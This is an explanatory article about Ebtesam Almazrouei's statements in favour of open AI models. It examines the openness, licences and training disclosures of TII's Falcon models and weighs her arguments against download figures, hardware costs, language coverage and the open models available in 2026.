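# Ebtesam Almazrouei's public case for open-source and open-weight AI models

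## Who is Ebtesam Almazrouei, and what did the Falcon releases make open?

Ebtesam Almazrouei is an Emirati AI researcher and official. In 2023 she headed the AI unit of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government. During her tenure that year, TII released Falcon, a family of language models that anyone could download. In press statements and interviews around those releases, she argued that AI benefits people most when everyone can use it and build on it. Falcon is the main practical example behind that argument. Some Falcon models were more open than others, and the openness of one changed from one week to the next.

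### From TII to the Department of Finance

TII's press release of 31 May 2023, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*, gives Almazrouei's title as Director of the AI Cross-Center Unit. A later speaker biography, in the Dubai International Project Management Forum's *Speakers of the 11th Edition*, describes her as the unit's founder and says she led the development of Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B. The research paper on the models, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), shares the credit among more people. It lists its authors alphabetically, so her name coming first doesn't indicate rank. Its appendix on contributions names her as one of three leaders, with Julien Launay and Mérouane Debbah, and as one of five people who wrote the paper. It credits others with the engineering and training.

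That paper, from November 2023, still lists TII as the authors' institution. By 13 February 2024 she was listed as founder of her own venture, AIE3, in the programme in the World Governments Summit's *Dr. Ebtesam Almazrouei* (2024). She gained a United Nations role in May 2024. Gulf Today's *Emirati woman spearheads building global AI ecosystems* (2024) reported that she would chair the board of the AI for Good Impact Initiative, which aimed to raise 20 million Swiss francs a year and bring more developing countries into the UN's AI for Good programme.

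The latest account of her posts is Emarat Al Youm's *«أول إماراتية» رائدة في الذكاء الاصطناعي توجّه رسالة لبنات الوطن* (2026), a newspaper report published on 18 November about a talk she gave in Dubai. It lists her as executive director for technology advisory affairs at Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, chair of the UN initiative, a member of Kazakhstan's AI council and a trustee of the American University of Sharjah. The forum biography, which is undated but mentions a 2025 honour, lists her as head of the same department's Office of AI & Advanced Technology. She may have changed jobs, or the Arabic and English titles may describe the same job; the November title is the safer one to use. It is unclear whether she still runs AIE3. The biography names the company in its heading but not in its text, and Emarat Al Youm's list omits it.

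Her best-documented statements on open models date from her time at TII, when she was an official presenting her employer's product. Some of the quotations come from press releases, which communications staff often draft. The statements may well reflect what she believes, but they are also TII's marketing, and readers cannot tell which parts are her own views.

### Weights and degrees of openness

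A language model such as Falcon predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of one. To make a prediction, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in this calculation that training adjusts, a little at a time, to improve the predictions. The number in a Falcon model's name is a count of its weights, so Falcon 40B has about 40 billion.

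After training, the weights are a large file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

With a closed model, the file stays with the developer or a licensed partner. A user of OpenAI's GPT-4 sends text to a company's servers and receives an answer. Even basic facts about such models can be hard to find. When Almazrouei and colleagues compared Falcon with its rivals, they relied on a CNBC report for the size of Google's PaLM 2 and on leaks for the size of GPT-4.

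An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. For AI to be open source in the strict sense, the developer must also provide the code, information about the training data, and a licence that lets people use, study, change and share the system. The distinction comes from ordinary software, where programmers write and edit source code and the computer runs a compiled version that is hard to read. Weights are somewhat like the compiled version. People can alter them by fine-tuning, but cannot work back from them to the data and decisions that produced them.

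TII made the same distinction. In its first Falcon licence, the *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0*, TII (2023) defined "Source" form to include software code and training datasets, and "Object" form to include a trained model, and offered Falcon in "Object form only". TII used looser language outside the licence. Almazrouei referred to an "open-source release" in her statement in the launch press release, which CXO Insight Middle East carried in May 2023.

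### What TII published

All three main models came with downloadable weights, and people could run them with publicly available software. The training data was only partly open. Most of it came from RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages that TII had filtered and stripped of duplicates. Almazrouei and colleagues put the English collection at 5,000 billion tokens, of which TII published an extract of 600 billion, or 12 per cent. Falcon 180B was trained on 3,500 billion tokens, so even if that run used the whole extract, outsiders could inspect only about a sixth of the largest model's training text.

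*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) states in its datasheet that anyone may use the extract under the ODC-By 1.0 licence, which requires attribution, provided they also follow the terms of Common Crawl, the web archive the pages came from. TII also released two smaller models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, trained on 350 billion tokens of the extract alone. Other researchers could use these models to test one of the team's main technical claims, that well-filtered web text can replace hand-picked collections as training data.

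The clearest gap in the releases is the training code. The team wrote its own software, Gigatron, to spread training over as many as 4,096 chips. Almazrouei and colleagues describe its methods at length and print a few fragments of pseudocode, but their closing list of published items includes only the models, the data extract and the research papers. An outside laboratory could therefore run Falcon, fine-tune it and study a sample of its data, but would have had to write its own training software and assemble most of the dataset to retrain the model from scratch.

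| | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in training | 1,500 billion | 1,000 billion | 3,500 billion |
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable | Downloadable after login and acceptance of terms |
| First licence | TII licence with royalties, May 2023 | TII licence with royalties, May 2023 | Separate TII licence, September 2023 |
| Licence in November 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Separate TII licence |
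| Training code | Not on the list of published items | Not on the list of published items | Not on the list of published items |

### The licences

TII launched Falcon 40B in late May 2023 for both business and research. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, TII's parent body, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), contrasted it with most language models, which it said were licensed only for non-commercial users. Falcon's licence allowed commercial use, but anyone who expected revenue from the model had to apply to TII for permission. They then owed TII 10 per cent of their revenue from it above $1 million a year, unless TII set another rate.

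Under the licence, a model trained on Falcon's outputs also counted as a derivative work, so its maker too needed TII's permission to earn money from it. Non-commercial users who passed on a modified Falcon had to supply the source form of their changes, although TII did not supply the source form of the original. In an introductory note, TII warned readers that the licence differed from other "open source" licences (TII's quotation marks) they might have seen.

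These terms soon changed. The National (2023) reported the launch on 25 May, and on 31 May TII announced that Falcon 40B was now royalty-free under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a work if they keep the required notices. In the press release, TII attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and quotes Almazrouei in support. The release mentions only the 40B model, but according to the November paper, Falcon 7B is also under Apache 2.0.

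TII released Falcon 180B, the largest of the three models, under different terms. The *Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0* (TII, 2023) requires no royalties for ordinary commercial use but sets two kinds of limit.

One condition concerns what people do with the model. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibits breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to hurt people, and defaming, disparaging or harassing others. Most of this is unsurprising, though "disparage", taken literally, would cover harsh criticism. TII may also revise the policy at any time, which is more unusual, and users must keep checking a web page to see whether they still comply. The copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but its conditions can change after someone has downloaded the model and built a business on it. Anyone who passes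 on the model, or a version of it, must include the same restrictions in their own terms.

The other limit concerns hosting. Under the terms described in TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a firm may build a product on Falcon 180B, charge for it and run the model on its own or rented machines. A cloud company may rent out those machines, but it needs a further licence from TII to run a shared copy of the model and sell access to it, or to sell a service for fine-tuning it. This restriction matters more for Falcon 180B than it would for a small model. Almazrouei and colleagues give a server with eight data-centre chips as an example of what Falcon 180B needs, and a shared service is the obvious way for people without such a machine to use the model.

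TII kept this approach after Almazrouei left. According to the *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), TII released its next model under its own licence, again based on Apache 2.0 with an acceptable use policy.

### Was Falcon open source?

Almazrouei and colleagues call Falcon 180B the best open-source model then available and describe the whole series as released under "permissive open-source licenses". The 180B model's licence does not meet the established definition of open-source software, which long predates Falcon. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* points out that limits on use and limits on hosting each take a licence outside that definition. Some people in the open-source world reject any limit on use, while others see such limits as a fair way to balance sharing against risk. Open Future considers the hosting clause, which it describes as anti-competitive,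 more controversial. That seems right, because a ban on harassment barely restricts honest users, whereas the hosting clause restricts lawful services.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the definition of open-source software, did not publish a definition specific to AI until October 2024, a year after the last of these releases. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must provide the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish all the data.

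By the 2024 standard, all three Falcon models are open-weight rather than open-source. Falcon 180B's licence is enough to disqualify it. Falcon 7B and 40B come closer, since Apache 2.0 grants all the necessary freedoms over the weights. They might also meet the data requirement on a lenient reading, because two research papers describe the filtering in detail and the public extract shows the result. They still fail because the training code is missing. TII could not have known this standard in 2023, but it is the right one to apply when people cite Falcon today as an example of open-source AI.

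### Why Abu Dhabi gave the models away

Perrigo (2024), writing in TIME, attributes the decision to release Falcon to Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary general of ATRC, who also chaired the defence technology group EDGE. The decision was not Almazrouei's alone, and may not have been hers at all. A team of 25 had built the model, and training it had cost several million dollars. In Perrigo's paraphrase, Al Bannai reasoned that if Falcon was as good as the team believed, the boost to the country's reputation would be enough of a return. He told Perrigo that before Falcon, "we were not on the map."

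TIME's *Faisal Al Bannai*, a profile from its 2024 list of influential people in AI, adds, again in paraphrase, that the release was meant to attract talent. It also reports his view that countries need a good open-source alternative to, in his words, "proprietary AI from the large players". That last reason is closest to Almazrouei's own case because it concerns what other countries gain.

At the launch in May 2023, he had given a different explanation. "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI," he told Reuters, and in The National's report he spoke of "disrupting LLM access", meaning access to large language models. He talked about reputation the following year, when the plan had visibly worked. The two accounts are compatible, since releasing a model can both help the community and bring good publicity, but the later one better explains why a government would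 pay for it.

Al Bannai did not intend to give everything away either. He told TIME that anyone can scrape public sources, but "the real jewel is in the private data." He said the country's advantage lay partly in its willingness to use private data, such as hospital records, to train future proprietary models for governments and companies.

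## Why does she say AI models should be open?

Almazrouei's reasons for opening Falcon mostly concern what other people could do with it, though she also presented it as a national achievement. Al Bannai, by contrast, explained the releases mainly by what Abu Dhabi gained from them. Almazrouei gave her reasons between May and September 2023, a sentence or two at a time, in press statements, an interview and a conference appearance. She never set out her reasoning at length, so readers have to infer several of its steps.

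### Access for all developers

She made her broadest claim on 12 September 2023 at CogX, a technology festival in London. In *Humanity can only benefit if AI is open to all*, a report for The National, Davies paraphrases her as saying that AI will bring the most benefit only if all developers have access to it and can feed their work back into the system. Davies also quotes her as saying that AI "should be accessible for everyone". The headline attributes to her the stronger claim that humanity cannot benefit at all unless AI is open, which neither the paraphrase nor the quotation supports.

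Almazrouei argues that everyone should have access to AI systems because people who can work with a system will improve it, and more people will improve it more. She and 13 co-authors give much the same reason in their research paper on Falcon, where they say they released the models to speed up research and "to enable community-driven improvements of large language models".

This works only if users' improvements get back to the original developer. In ordinary open-source projects, a programmer who fixes a fault submits the fix, and the maintainers add it to the shared code. Models have no equally simple process. A hospital that fine-tunes Falcon on medical text ends up with a second set of weights, and TII cannot easily merge thousands of such variants into the original. Methods, datasets and fault reports are easier to return, but only if users choose to share them. TII's switch to the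 more generous Apache licence removed an earlier requirement that some users share their changes, so TII then relied more on users' goodwill.

Her argument also needs a reason why developers should hold the weights, since they could already build products on GPT-4 by paying for OpenAI's service. Amazon Web Services, the cloud company whose machines TII used to train Falcon, said in June 2023 that users could download the weights, inspect them and deploy them anywhere. A developer who holds the weights can also alter the model and keep using it after its maker stops supporting it. These points would have supported her conclusion well, but Davies's report doesn't include such an explanation from her.

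"Everyone" is imprecise here too. TII had launched Falcon 180B six days before CogX. Sharma reports in *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI development* that it worked in English, German, Spanish and French, with limited ability in seven more European languages. Arabic was not among them, although Almazrouei had led the team behind Noor, an Arabic model, the year before. A developer working in Arabic could download and fine-tune Falcon 180B, but would have needed suitable text and a lot of computing power to make it useful.

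### Transparency and accountability

On 25 May 2023, The National published an interview with her about the release of Falcon 40B. In *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, Warner paraphrases her as saying that access to the weights promotes transparency and accountability and supports research. This amounts to an argument that developers should publish the weights because outsiders who have them can examine a model and hold its makers to account.

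The wording may not be hers. TII's unsigned press release of the same day, which CXO Insight Middle East carried as *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B"* (2023), gives nearly the same reasons. In the interview, Warner directly quotes her on Abu Dhabi's "commitment to fostering collaboration across sectors and driving advancements in generative AI", and the release contains the identical phrase without attributing it to anyone. The interview is therefore weak evidence of what she thought independently of the launch.

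The premise about transparency is partly right. With a model's weights, researchers can run tests that the developer has not approved and examine the model's internal computations as well as its answers. They can also repeat a test on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a closed model between tests. But the weights do not reveal the training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, has separate criteria for published papers, documentation of the data, and licences for the data and training code.

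TII has since praised much fuller disclosure. TII's *The UAE's big bet on openness is paying off* describes K2 Think V2, which the Abu Dhabi company G42, the chip maker Cerebras and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, released in January 2026. They also released the training data, copies of the model from different stages of training and the instructions for building it. Outsiders can trace how the model was made in far more detail than Falcon's partial data extract allowed.

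The Falcon paper makes a better argument for transparency than the interview does. Almazrouei and her colleagues complain that developers held back research by barely documenting the leading models of the time, so they describe Falcon's training at length. The complaint is fair, but it is an argument for documentation, which a company could publish without releasing its weights.

Accountability takes more than inspection, because somebody must also be able to demand an answer from the developer and penalize it if the answer is bad. A researcher who discovers that Falcon gives dangerous medical advice can publish the finding, which may embarrass TII into fixing the next version. But TII cannot recall the copies already in use. It is also unclear whether TII or the firm that put the model into a medical product should answer for the harm. Almazrouei did not say who would be accountable or to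 whom.

### Computing power for research

Warner also paraphrases her as saying that computing power is usually too expensive for developers, and that giving them access to it can speed up data analysis and discoveries in energy, health care and sustainability. According to the Reuters report *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (The Express Tribune, 2023), she said TII wanted to support uses beyond chatbots, including engineering and coding.

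Through an accompanying programme, TII invited scientists, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose uses for Falcon, and promised the best proposals free computing power for training. VentureOne, the commercial arm of TII's parent body, would provide this and help turn the ideas into products. The release's comparison of computing power to "fuel" for innovation comes from Ray Johnson, then TII's chief executive, not Almazrouei.

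Her argument treats two ways of saving money as one. The first is free computing power, a subsidy that a company with a closed model could also offer. The second is open weights, which save users the cost of training a model. According to Almazrouei and colleagues, Falcon 180B took 43,500 petaflop-days to train. One petaflop-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second. A university department that downloads the model gets the result of that work for free.

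Anyone who downloads an open model still needs hardware to run it. Falcon 7B can run on a good laptop, but Falcon 180B needs a data-centre server. The models' release alone therefore did most for people who already had such servers or could manage with a small model. The grants were for applicants whom TII and VentureOne selected. The press release, as published by CXO Insight Middle East, describes the grants as a form of investment and refers to "commercial viability" as well as benefits to society, so a useful public health project with no prospect of revenue might have struggled to win one.

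For her argument to hold, a lack of computing power must also be what is holding the research back. At CogX she gave drug discovery as an example and said that finding a solution could take "a few days" instead of three years. The quotation is about the speed of AI, so a closed model would fit the example equally well, and Davies's report doesn't name a drug or system behind the figures. Even after researchers find a promising compound, clinical trials take years, and faster computing does little to shorten them.

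Confidentiality links open weights to medical research more directly. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company but free to process them on its own machines. Al Bannai came close to this point when Reuters asked him about privacy and he said that TII would not have access to the data users put into the model. Almazrouei does not make this argument in her reported remarks.

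### Royalties and inclusion

TII dropped its royalties on Falcon 40B six days after the launch. In the press release, reproduced in AIwire's *Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023), Almazrouei said, "Waiving Falcon 40B royalties promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society." The reasoning is that fees exclude people.

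That is true only for people the fee was keeping out. The standard royalty had applied only to high revenues, so the waiver saved money for successful businesses, while a student or a village clinic had never owed anything. Small firms did gain in other ways. They no longer needed TII's permission to earn money from the model, and a start-up may find it easier to attract investors if it won't owe royalties on future sales. The release also mentions patent rights and easier licence management, which are probably worth more to a small company than the royalty was. But TII makes those points itself, and Almazrouei doesn't mention them in her quotation, where she talks about social cohesion instead.

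It is hard to see how a licence change would bring about the inclusion Almazrouei praised in May. Free models could help poorer users catch up, or they could help firms that already have engineers and data pull further ahead. Her claim needs evidence about who uses the models, and she gave none. Her launch statements for Falcon 180B that September also did not explain how the model's limits on hosting fitted with inclusion.

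### Later innovation

At the launch of Falcon 180B on 6 September 2023, Almazrouei said that open access makes the potential of scientific advances available "to fuel the innovations of tomorrow" (quoted in Sharma). Arab News' *Abu Dhabi research center launches Falcon 180B model* (2023) also quotes her as saying that TII was "thrilled to share its limitless potential with the world". The argument is that new work builds on earlier work, so a model that anyone can build on will lead to more new work.

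This claim depends less on what users do than her claim at CogX, because nothing has to come back to TII. A company that builds a product on Falcon and keeps its changes secret still counts as a success, but only if it would not have built the product anyway. By that September developers could also download Meta's Llama 2, so the relevant gain was whatever Falcon 180B made possible that Llama 2 did not. TII reported that its model did better on several benchmarks, which is some evidence of added value, though higher scores don't show that the model led to new inventions.

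Sharma and Arab News both report that more than 12 million developers had adopted and deployed the first Falcon. Neither says who counted them or how. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how many developers took up the model, and could include some who used it only briefly.

The argument also depends on someone paying for the next model. A company has less reason to spend millions on training if its competitors can use the result for free. Other funders may not value the publicity as highly as Abu Dhabi did. Almazrouei does not address this problem in her statements.

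### Access or a say

People often say open models can "democratise" AI. The word can mean that more people get to use a model, or that more people get to decide which languages it handles, what text it learns from, what it refuses to do and on what terms its owner releases it.

Falcon gave people access, but TII made the other decisions itself. Users could fine-tune their own copies, which customers of a closed model may not be able to do, but they had no say in the next version. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observes that others often treat the Global South as a market of users rather than as an equal partner in creating and governing AI, and that many in the Global South see themselves that way too. A release like Falcon can leave this unchanged, since a developer in Nairobi who switches to it from OpenAI's service gains some freedom but is still a user.

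Almazrouei's statements are nearly all about access. She came closest to describing a say for developers at CogX, when she spoke of them feeding work back, but TII would still choose which contributions to adopt. Building Falcon did give the UAE a say over its own technology, but that is a reason for countries to train their own models, and it would apply even if TII had never released the weights.

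The best-known remarks about control of AI came from Almazrouei's colleagues, though she may well agree with them. At the Falcon 180B launch, Al Bannai said that TII was "committed to democratising access to advanced AI" and that a "select few" should not control its impact. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, made a similar remark about "a handful of people" in November 2024, as *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case* (Combs, 2024) reports.

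### The condition of responsible development

At CogX, Almazrouei put a condition on openness, saying "the most important thing" is to develop and deploy AI "responsibly and ethically" while making it accessible. Taken literally, this puts responsibility above access and implies that some models should stay closed. She did not say what would justify keeping a model closed.

She addressed the condition to builders, telling the audience to be sure, when building a solution, that "your heart is committed to safeguarding the AI responsibility". This is reasonable advice for a company that both builds and runs a closed model. With an open-weight model, strangers do much of the deploying, and some of them will not share that commitment. In her reported remarks, she does not explain how the condition applies to them. Warner had mentioned in May the worry at Google and OpenAI that people could use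 language models to spread misinformation, but the article includes no reply from her.

TII addressed misuse through a licence. Zawya's *UAE's Falcon 180B breaks boundaries*, a press release from September 2023, links responsible use to the model's licence and acceptable use policy, though it does so in its own text and not in Almazrouei's quotation. The paper she co-signed likewise lists Falcon 180B under a "Responsible use license". Such terms give TII grounds to act against misuse it knows about, but misuse of a downloaded model is hard to detect. TII's lack of access to users' data, which Al Bannai had presented as good for privacy, makes it harder.

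Hacid later said that TII was building tools to observe how people use Falcon and to prevent misuse, according to TII's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*. People who run the model on their own machines could presumably leave those tools out.

### Gaps in the record

Almazrouei does not appear to have published an opinion article on open models in English or Arabic. Apart from the research paper, the nearest thing to a signed statement is a June 2023 blog post she co-wrote for AWS, *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*. It is mainly about how TII trained the model on Amazon's cloud.

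Other quotations from that year add little, and their repetition looks more like the work of a press office than a developing position. Telecom Review's *AWS supports open source launch of UAE's first language model* quotes her as saying that the release gave researchers, entrepreneurs and organisations the opportunity to use Falcon 40B. A similar line about "widespread access" appears in CXOToday's *TII trains its state-of-the-art LLM Falcon 40B on AWS*, which gives her job title but not her name. A statement from late September expresses the same sentiment about Falcon 180B, which it calls an "open-access tool".

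Her public interest in the subject seems to begin with Falcon. In a 2022 interview with Khaleej Times, she discussed women in science, the UAE's AI strategy and Noor, but not open models. There is little record of her views on the subject after she left TII. Zawya's 2024 press release, *Emirati AI expert and Chairperson of AI for Good Impact Initiative recognised*, describes her UN initiative's aims as "inclusive" and ethical AI, but does not quote her. The talk that Emarat Al Youm reported in November 2026 was about her career and included advice for young Emirati women.

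Almazrouei does not appear to have argued that open models would help the Global South in particular, or that they would reduce American companies' dominance of AI. Both arguments might be expected of her, since she led a Gulf laboratory that competed with OpenAI and Google and went on to chair a UN initiative meant to help developing countries. Al Bannai's remark to TIME about an alternative to the "large players" is closer to the second argument than anything traceable to her.

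## Do open models spread the benefits of AI as she says?

Some of Almazrouei's claims can be checked, although she offered no figures of her own. Others have since counted downloads and research papers, and officials from poorer countries have described what they need from AI. Her claim about research holds up best. Her claim about access for everyone is weaker, because running a large model requires hardware, electricity and skilled staff, which a free licence doesn't provide.

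### Falcon's uptake

The Wilson Center's *The Rise of AI in the Global South* gives some of the few public figures on how much Falcon models are used. In July 2024, one of the 2023 Falcon models had 128,647 downloads on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models. A larger second-generation model had 26,271. The Wilson Center also counted 95 papers from 2023 and 2024 that used Falcon models, on subjects from medical triage to chemistry.

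These numbers are far below the 12 million developers who, according to press reports, had used the first Falcon by September 2023. The periods differ, and interest was probably higher in Falcon's first summer. But common estimates at the time put the number of software developers worldwide at around 30 million, and it is hard to believe that over a third of them had deployed Falcon within four months. Twelve million is more plausible as a count of downloads.

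A download shows only that a person or a program fetched the model's files. Some automated systems fetch them again at every restart, which inflates the count, while a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it. The totals also don't show which countries the users were in. The Wilson Center itself says real-world use of open models is hard to measure.

The papers are better evidence, since their authors had to do some work with the model. Ninety-five papers in two years is a modest contribution to research, although some of these researchers could presumably have used Meta's Llama instead.

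### The cost of running a model

A model's weights have to fit in the computer's fast memory for it to run at a useful speed. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes (GB) and Falcon 180B's weights take up 360 GB. The model needs further memory for the text it is processing. TII's *Falcon-180B*, the page that accompanies the download, recommends eight chips for this model, which have 640 GB of memory between them.

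Engineers can reduce the memory a model needs by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, so that it takes up fewer bits. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, Falcon 7B shrinks to about 3.5 GB and Falcon 180B to about 90 GB. The actual reduction is slightly less than fourfold, because the software also stores the scales it uses to turn the rounded values back into usable weights. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, reports that four-bit compression lets Falcon 180B run on a single H200, a newer chip with more memory, with some loss of accuracy. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, which a university or ministry could afford but most students and rural clinics could not.

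Leading open models have since grown much larger. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. That is more than 15 times as many as Falcon 180B.

| Model | Weights at two bytes each | Weights at half a byte each | Who could run the compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | Someone with an ordinary laptop |
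| Falcon 40B | 80 GB | 20 GB | Someone with a high-end gaming computer |
| Falcon 180B | 360 GB | 90 GB | An organisation with one large data-centre chip |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | An organisation with ten or more such chips |

*A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) objects that Falcon 180B's memory needs contradict one of the main advantages of open models, being able to run them on consumer hardware. That is a fair objection for the largest model. But people can rent hardware or, where the licence allows it, pay a company that runs the model for many customers at once.

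### Languages

TII's list of languages for Falcon 180B includes English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, which are useful in poorer countries because they are official languages across much of Africa and Latin America. But the list left out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and most of the other languages that people in poorer countries speak at home. A model "accessible for everyone", in Almazrouei's phrase, would have to support more of these languages.

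TII did not announce Falcon Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter model, until May 2025, twenty months after Falcon 180B and after Almazrouei had left.

Outsiders can add a language by fine-tuning, but many languages have little digital text. The resulting model can also be expensive to run, because software built around European text tends to split words in other scripts into many more tokens, and each token takes computing power.

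### The 2025 panel

On 10 July 2025, Almazrouei moderated a half-hour panel on the AI divide at AI for Good, the UN's AI summit in Geneva. Digital Watch's *What policy levers can bridge the AI divide?* (2025) includes a transcript. She asked the panellists what bridging the divide meant for their countries or regions, how the Philippines could carry out an AI strategy across thousands of islands, what Zimbabwe's biggest opportunity was, and what success would look like in a year. She also noted that 2.6 billion people were still offline and that some rural communities lacked electricity.

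The answers were mostly about connectivity, skills and languages. Lacina Kone, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, said that AI "sits on the broadband". He said that only 15 to 20 per cent of Africans lacked coverage. He saw a bigger problem in the many people who had coverage but did not use it, because of the cost of data and devices, a lack of local content and poor online security. He also wanted Africans to train models in their own languages, of which there are more than 2,000, to avoid "riding in someone else's future".

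Emmy Lou Versoza Delfin of the Philippines described 17,000 free Wi-Fi sites and a national AI skills scheme. Tatenda Mavetera, Zimbabwe's technology minister, talked about rural access and about equipping 6,000 farm advisers with devices and satellite internet. Costa Rica's vice minister, Hubert Vargas Picado, said connectivity there had reached 85 per cent but AI use was much lower. Jurate Soviene, a Lithuanian regulator, worried about older people who find digital tools frightening.

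Nobody in the transcript mentions open-source or open-weight models. The text is badly garbled, so a passing remark could be missing, but a proper discussion would still be recognizable. The transcript also attributes some words to the wrong speakers. A call to put more effort into "writing our data in our own languages" appears under Almazrouei's name but continues Soviene's sentence, so it is not safe to quote as Almazrouei's view.

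She was moderating, so her silence on open models doesn't mean she had changed her mind. The officials' answers matter more, and none of them complained of having no model to download when she asked about the AI divide. They did have broadband and training programmes to promote, which may partly explain their emphasis. Open weights would help most directly with Kone's wish for African-language models, since his members could adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one from scratch, but he did not make that connection.

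### How open models can help poorer countries

*An Open Door*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they do. Large language models are expensive to build but relatively cheap to fine-tune, so a country that starts from an open model can skip most of the expense and spend its money on local text and programmers. It is also less tied to one supplier.

In 2023, Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili to produce UlizaLlama, a model intended for its text-message service, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. A small health organisation could hardly have trained a model of that quality from scratch. Almazrouei seems to have had this kind of use in mind, although the base model was Meta's.

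Governments are using open models too. At the United Nations' *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models* (2026), Masayuki Yamada of Japan's Digital Agency said his government was rolling out an AI system built on open models to 180,000 civil servants. New York State's chief AI officer said closed coding tools had become expensive because the state paid according to use, so its keenest users cost the most. Open models had no usage charge, but the state had to pay for machines and maintain the software itself. Both governments are rich. A poorer one would presumably welcome the savings even more but find it harder to pay for the machines and engineers.

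At the same meeting, Morocco's digital minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, argued that open models let poorer countries inspect the technology and adapt it to their own languages and laws. But she added that "openness alone is not enough" and that it must be supported by data, computing power, skills and institutions. An official from the UN Development Programme said that 70 per cent of the 1.2 billion people AI had reached were in developing countries, but only 5 per cent of Africa's AI innovators had the computing power they needed. She also said that many governments had never deliberately chosen between open and closed models.

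Together these figures suggest that many people in poorer countries already use AI, but far fewer can build with it. Open weights are mainly useful to builders. Other people may benefit indirectly, as Jacaranda's patients could without downloading a model.

### Dependence on chips and data

The main objection is that a country can hold a model's weights and still depend on foreigners for nearly everything else. Falcon, the national model that Almazrouei and colleagues built for Abu Dhabi, is an example. Abu Dhabi could afford to train it, but still needed American-designed chips in Amazon's cloud.

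China has a similar problem. CSIS reports that only two of 22 models developed solely by Chinese laboratories in 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Poorer countries lack more basic infrastructure. According to CSIS, only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access. Data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, not far below the 430 to 500 that all the region's households are likely to use in 2030.

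Yamada thought that data might matter even more than computing power. Lawyers wrote 140 multiple-choice questions for a project to check whether AI models understood Japanese law. On seven questions, three models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official one. The lawyers rechecked these and found errors or ambiguities in four. Yamada concluded that a country has to write and check its own tests, because otherwise outsiders decide what counts as a right answer. Writing and checking tests is cheaper than building a data centre, and poorer countries could start now.

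The objection does not defeat the case for open models, because users of closed models also depend on foreign chips and data, as well as the developer's permission. A government that runs an open model can at least change cloud providers or move the model to its own machines. This gives it some independence, though much less than the word "sovereignty" implies.

### The supply of open models in 2026

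When TII released Falcon 180B, it could plausibly call the model the best open one available. Chinese developers now lead in open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that puts test scores from different years on a common scale. For each leading open model, Raschka looked for the date when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

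On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model, so its size depends partly on when it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates cover only public models, and companies may have stronger ones they have not released.

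The open models of 2023 were further behind. Almazrouei and her co-authors estimated that they trailed closed models by about 18 months in the computing power used for training. Test scores measure something different, but a lag of three or four months on either measure helps her argument. An organisation that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets roughly what paying customers of the best closed model had in early autumn.

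An organisation also needs somewhere to run an open model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained successor to Kimi K3 of about the same size, so its hardware needs are similar. Most organisations will have to rent access from a company that hosts it. Competition between hosts may keep the price down. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports Mozilla's finding that Chinese open models are far cheaper to use than American frontier models.

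### K2 Horizon and control

Abu Dhabi still supplies open models, though its most open release now comes from a university. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. MBZUAI (2026) says the smallest can run on a watch and the 7B model on a phone. The models and code are under Apache 2.0, so anyone may host them, which was not true of Falcon 180B. Amazon Web Services and Cerebras were among the companies offering access at launch.

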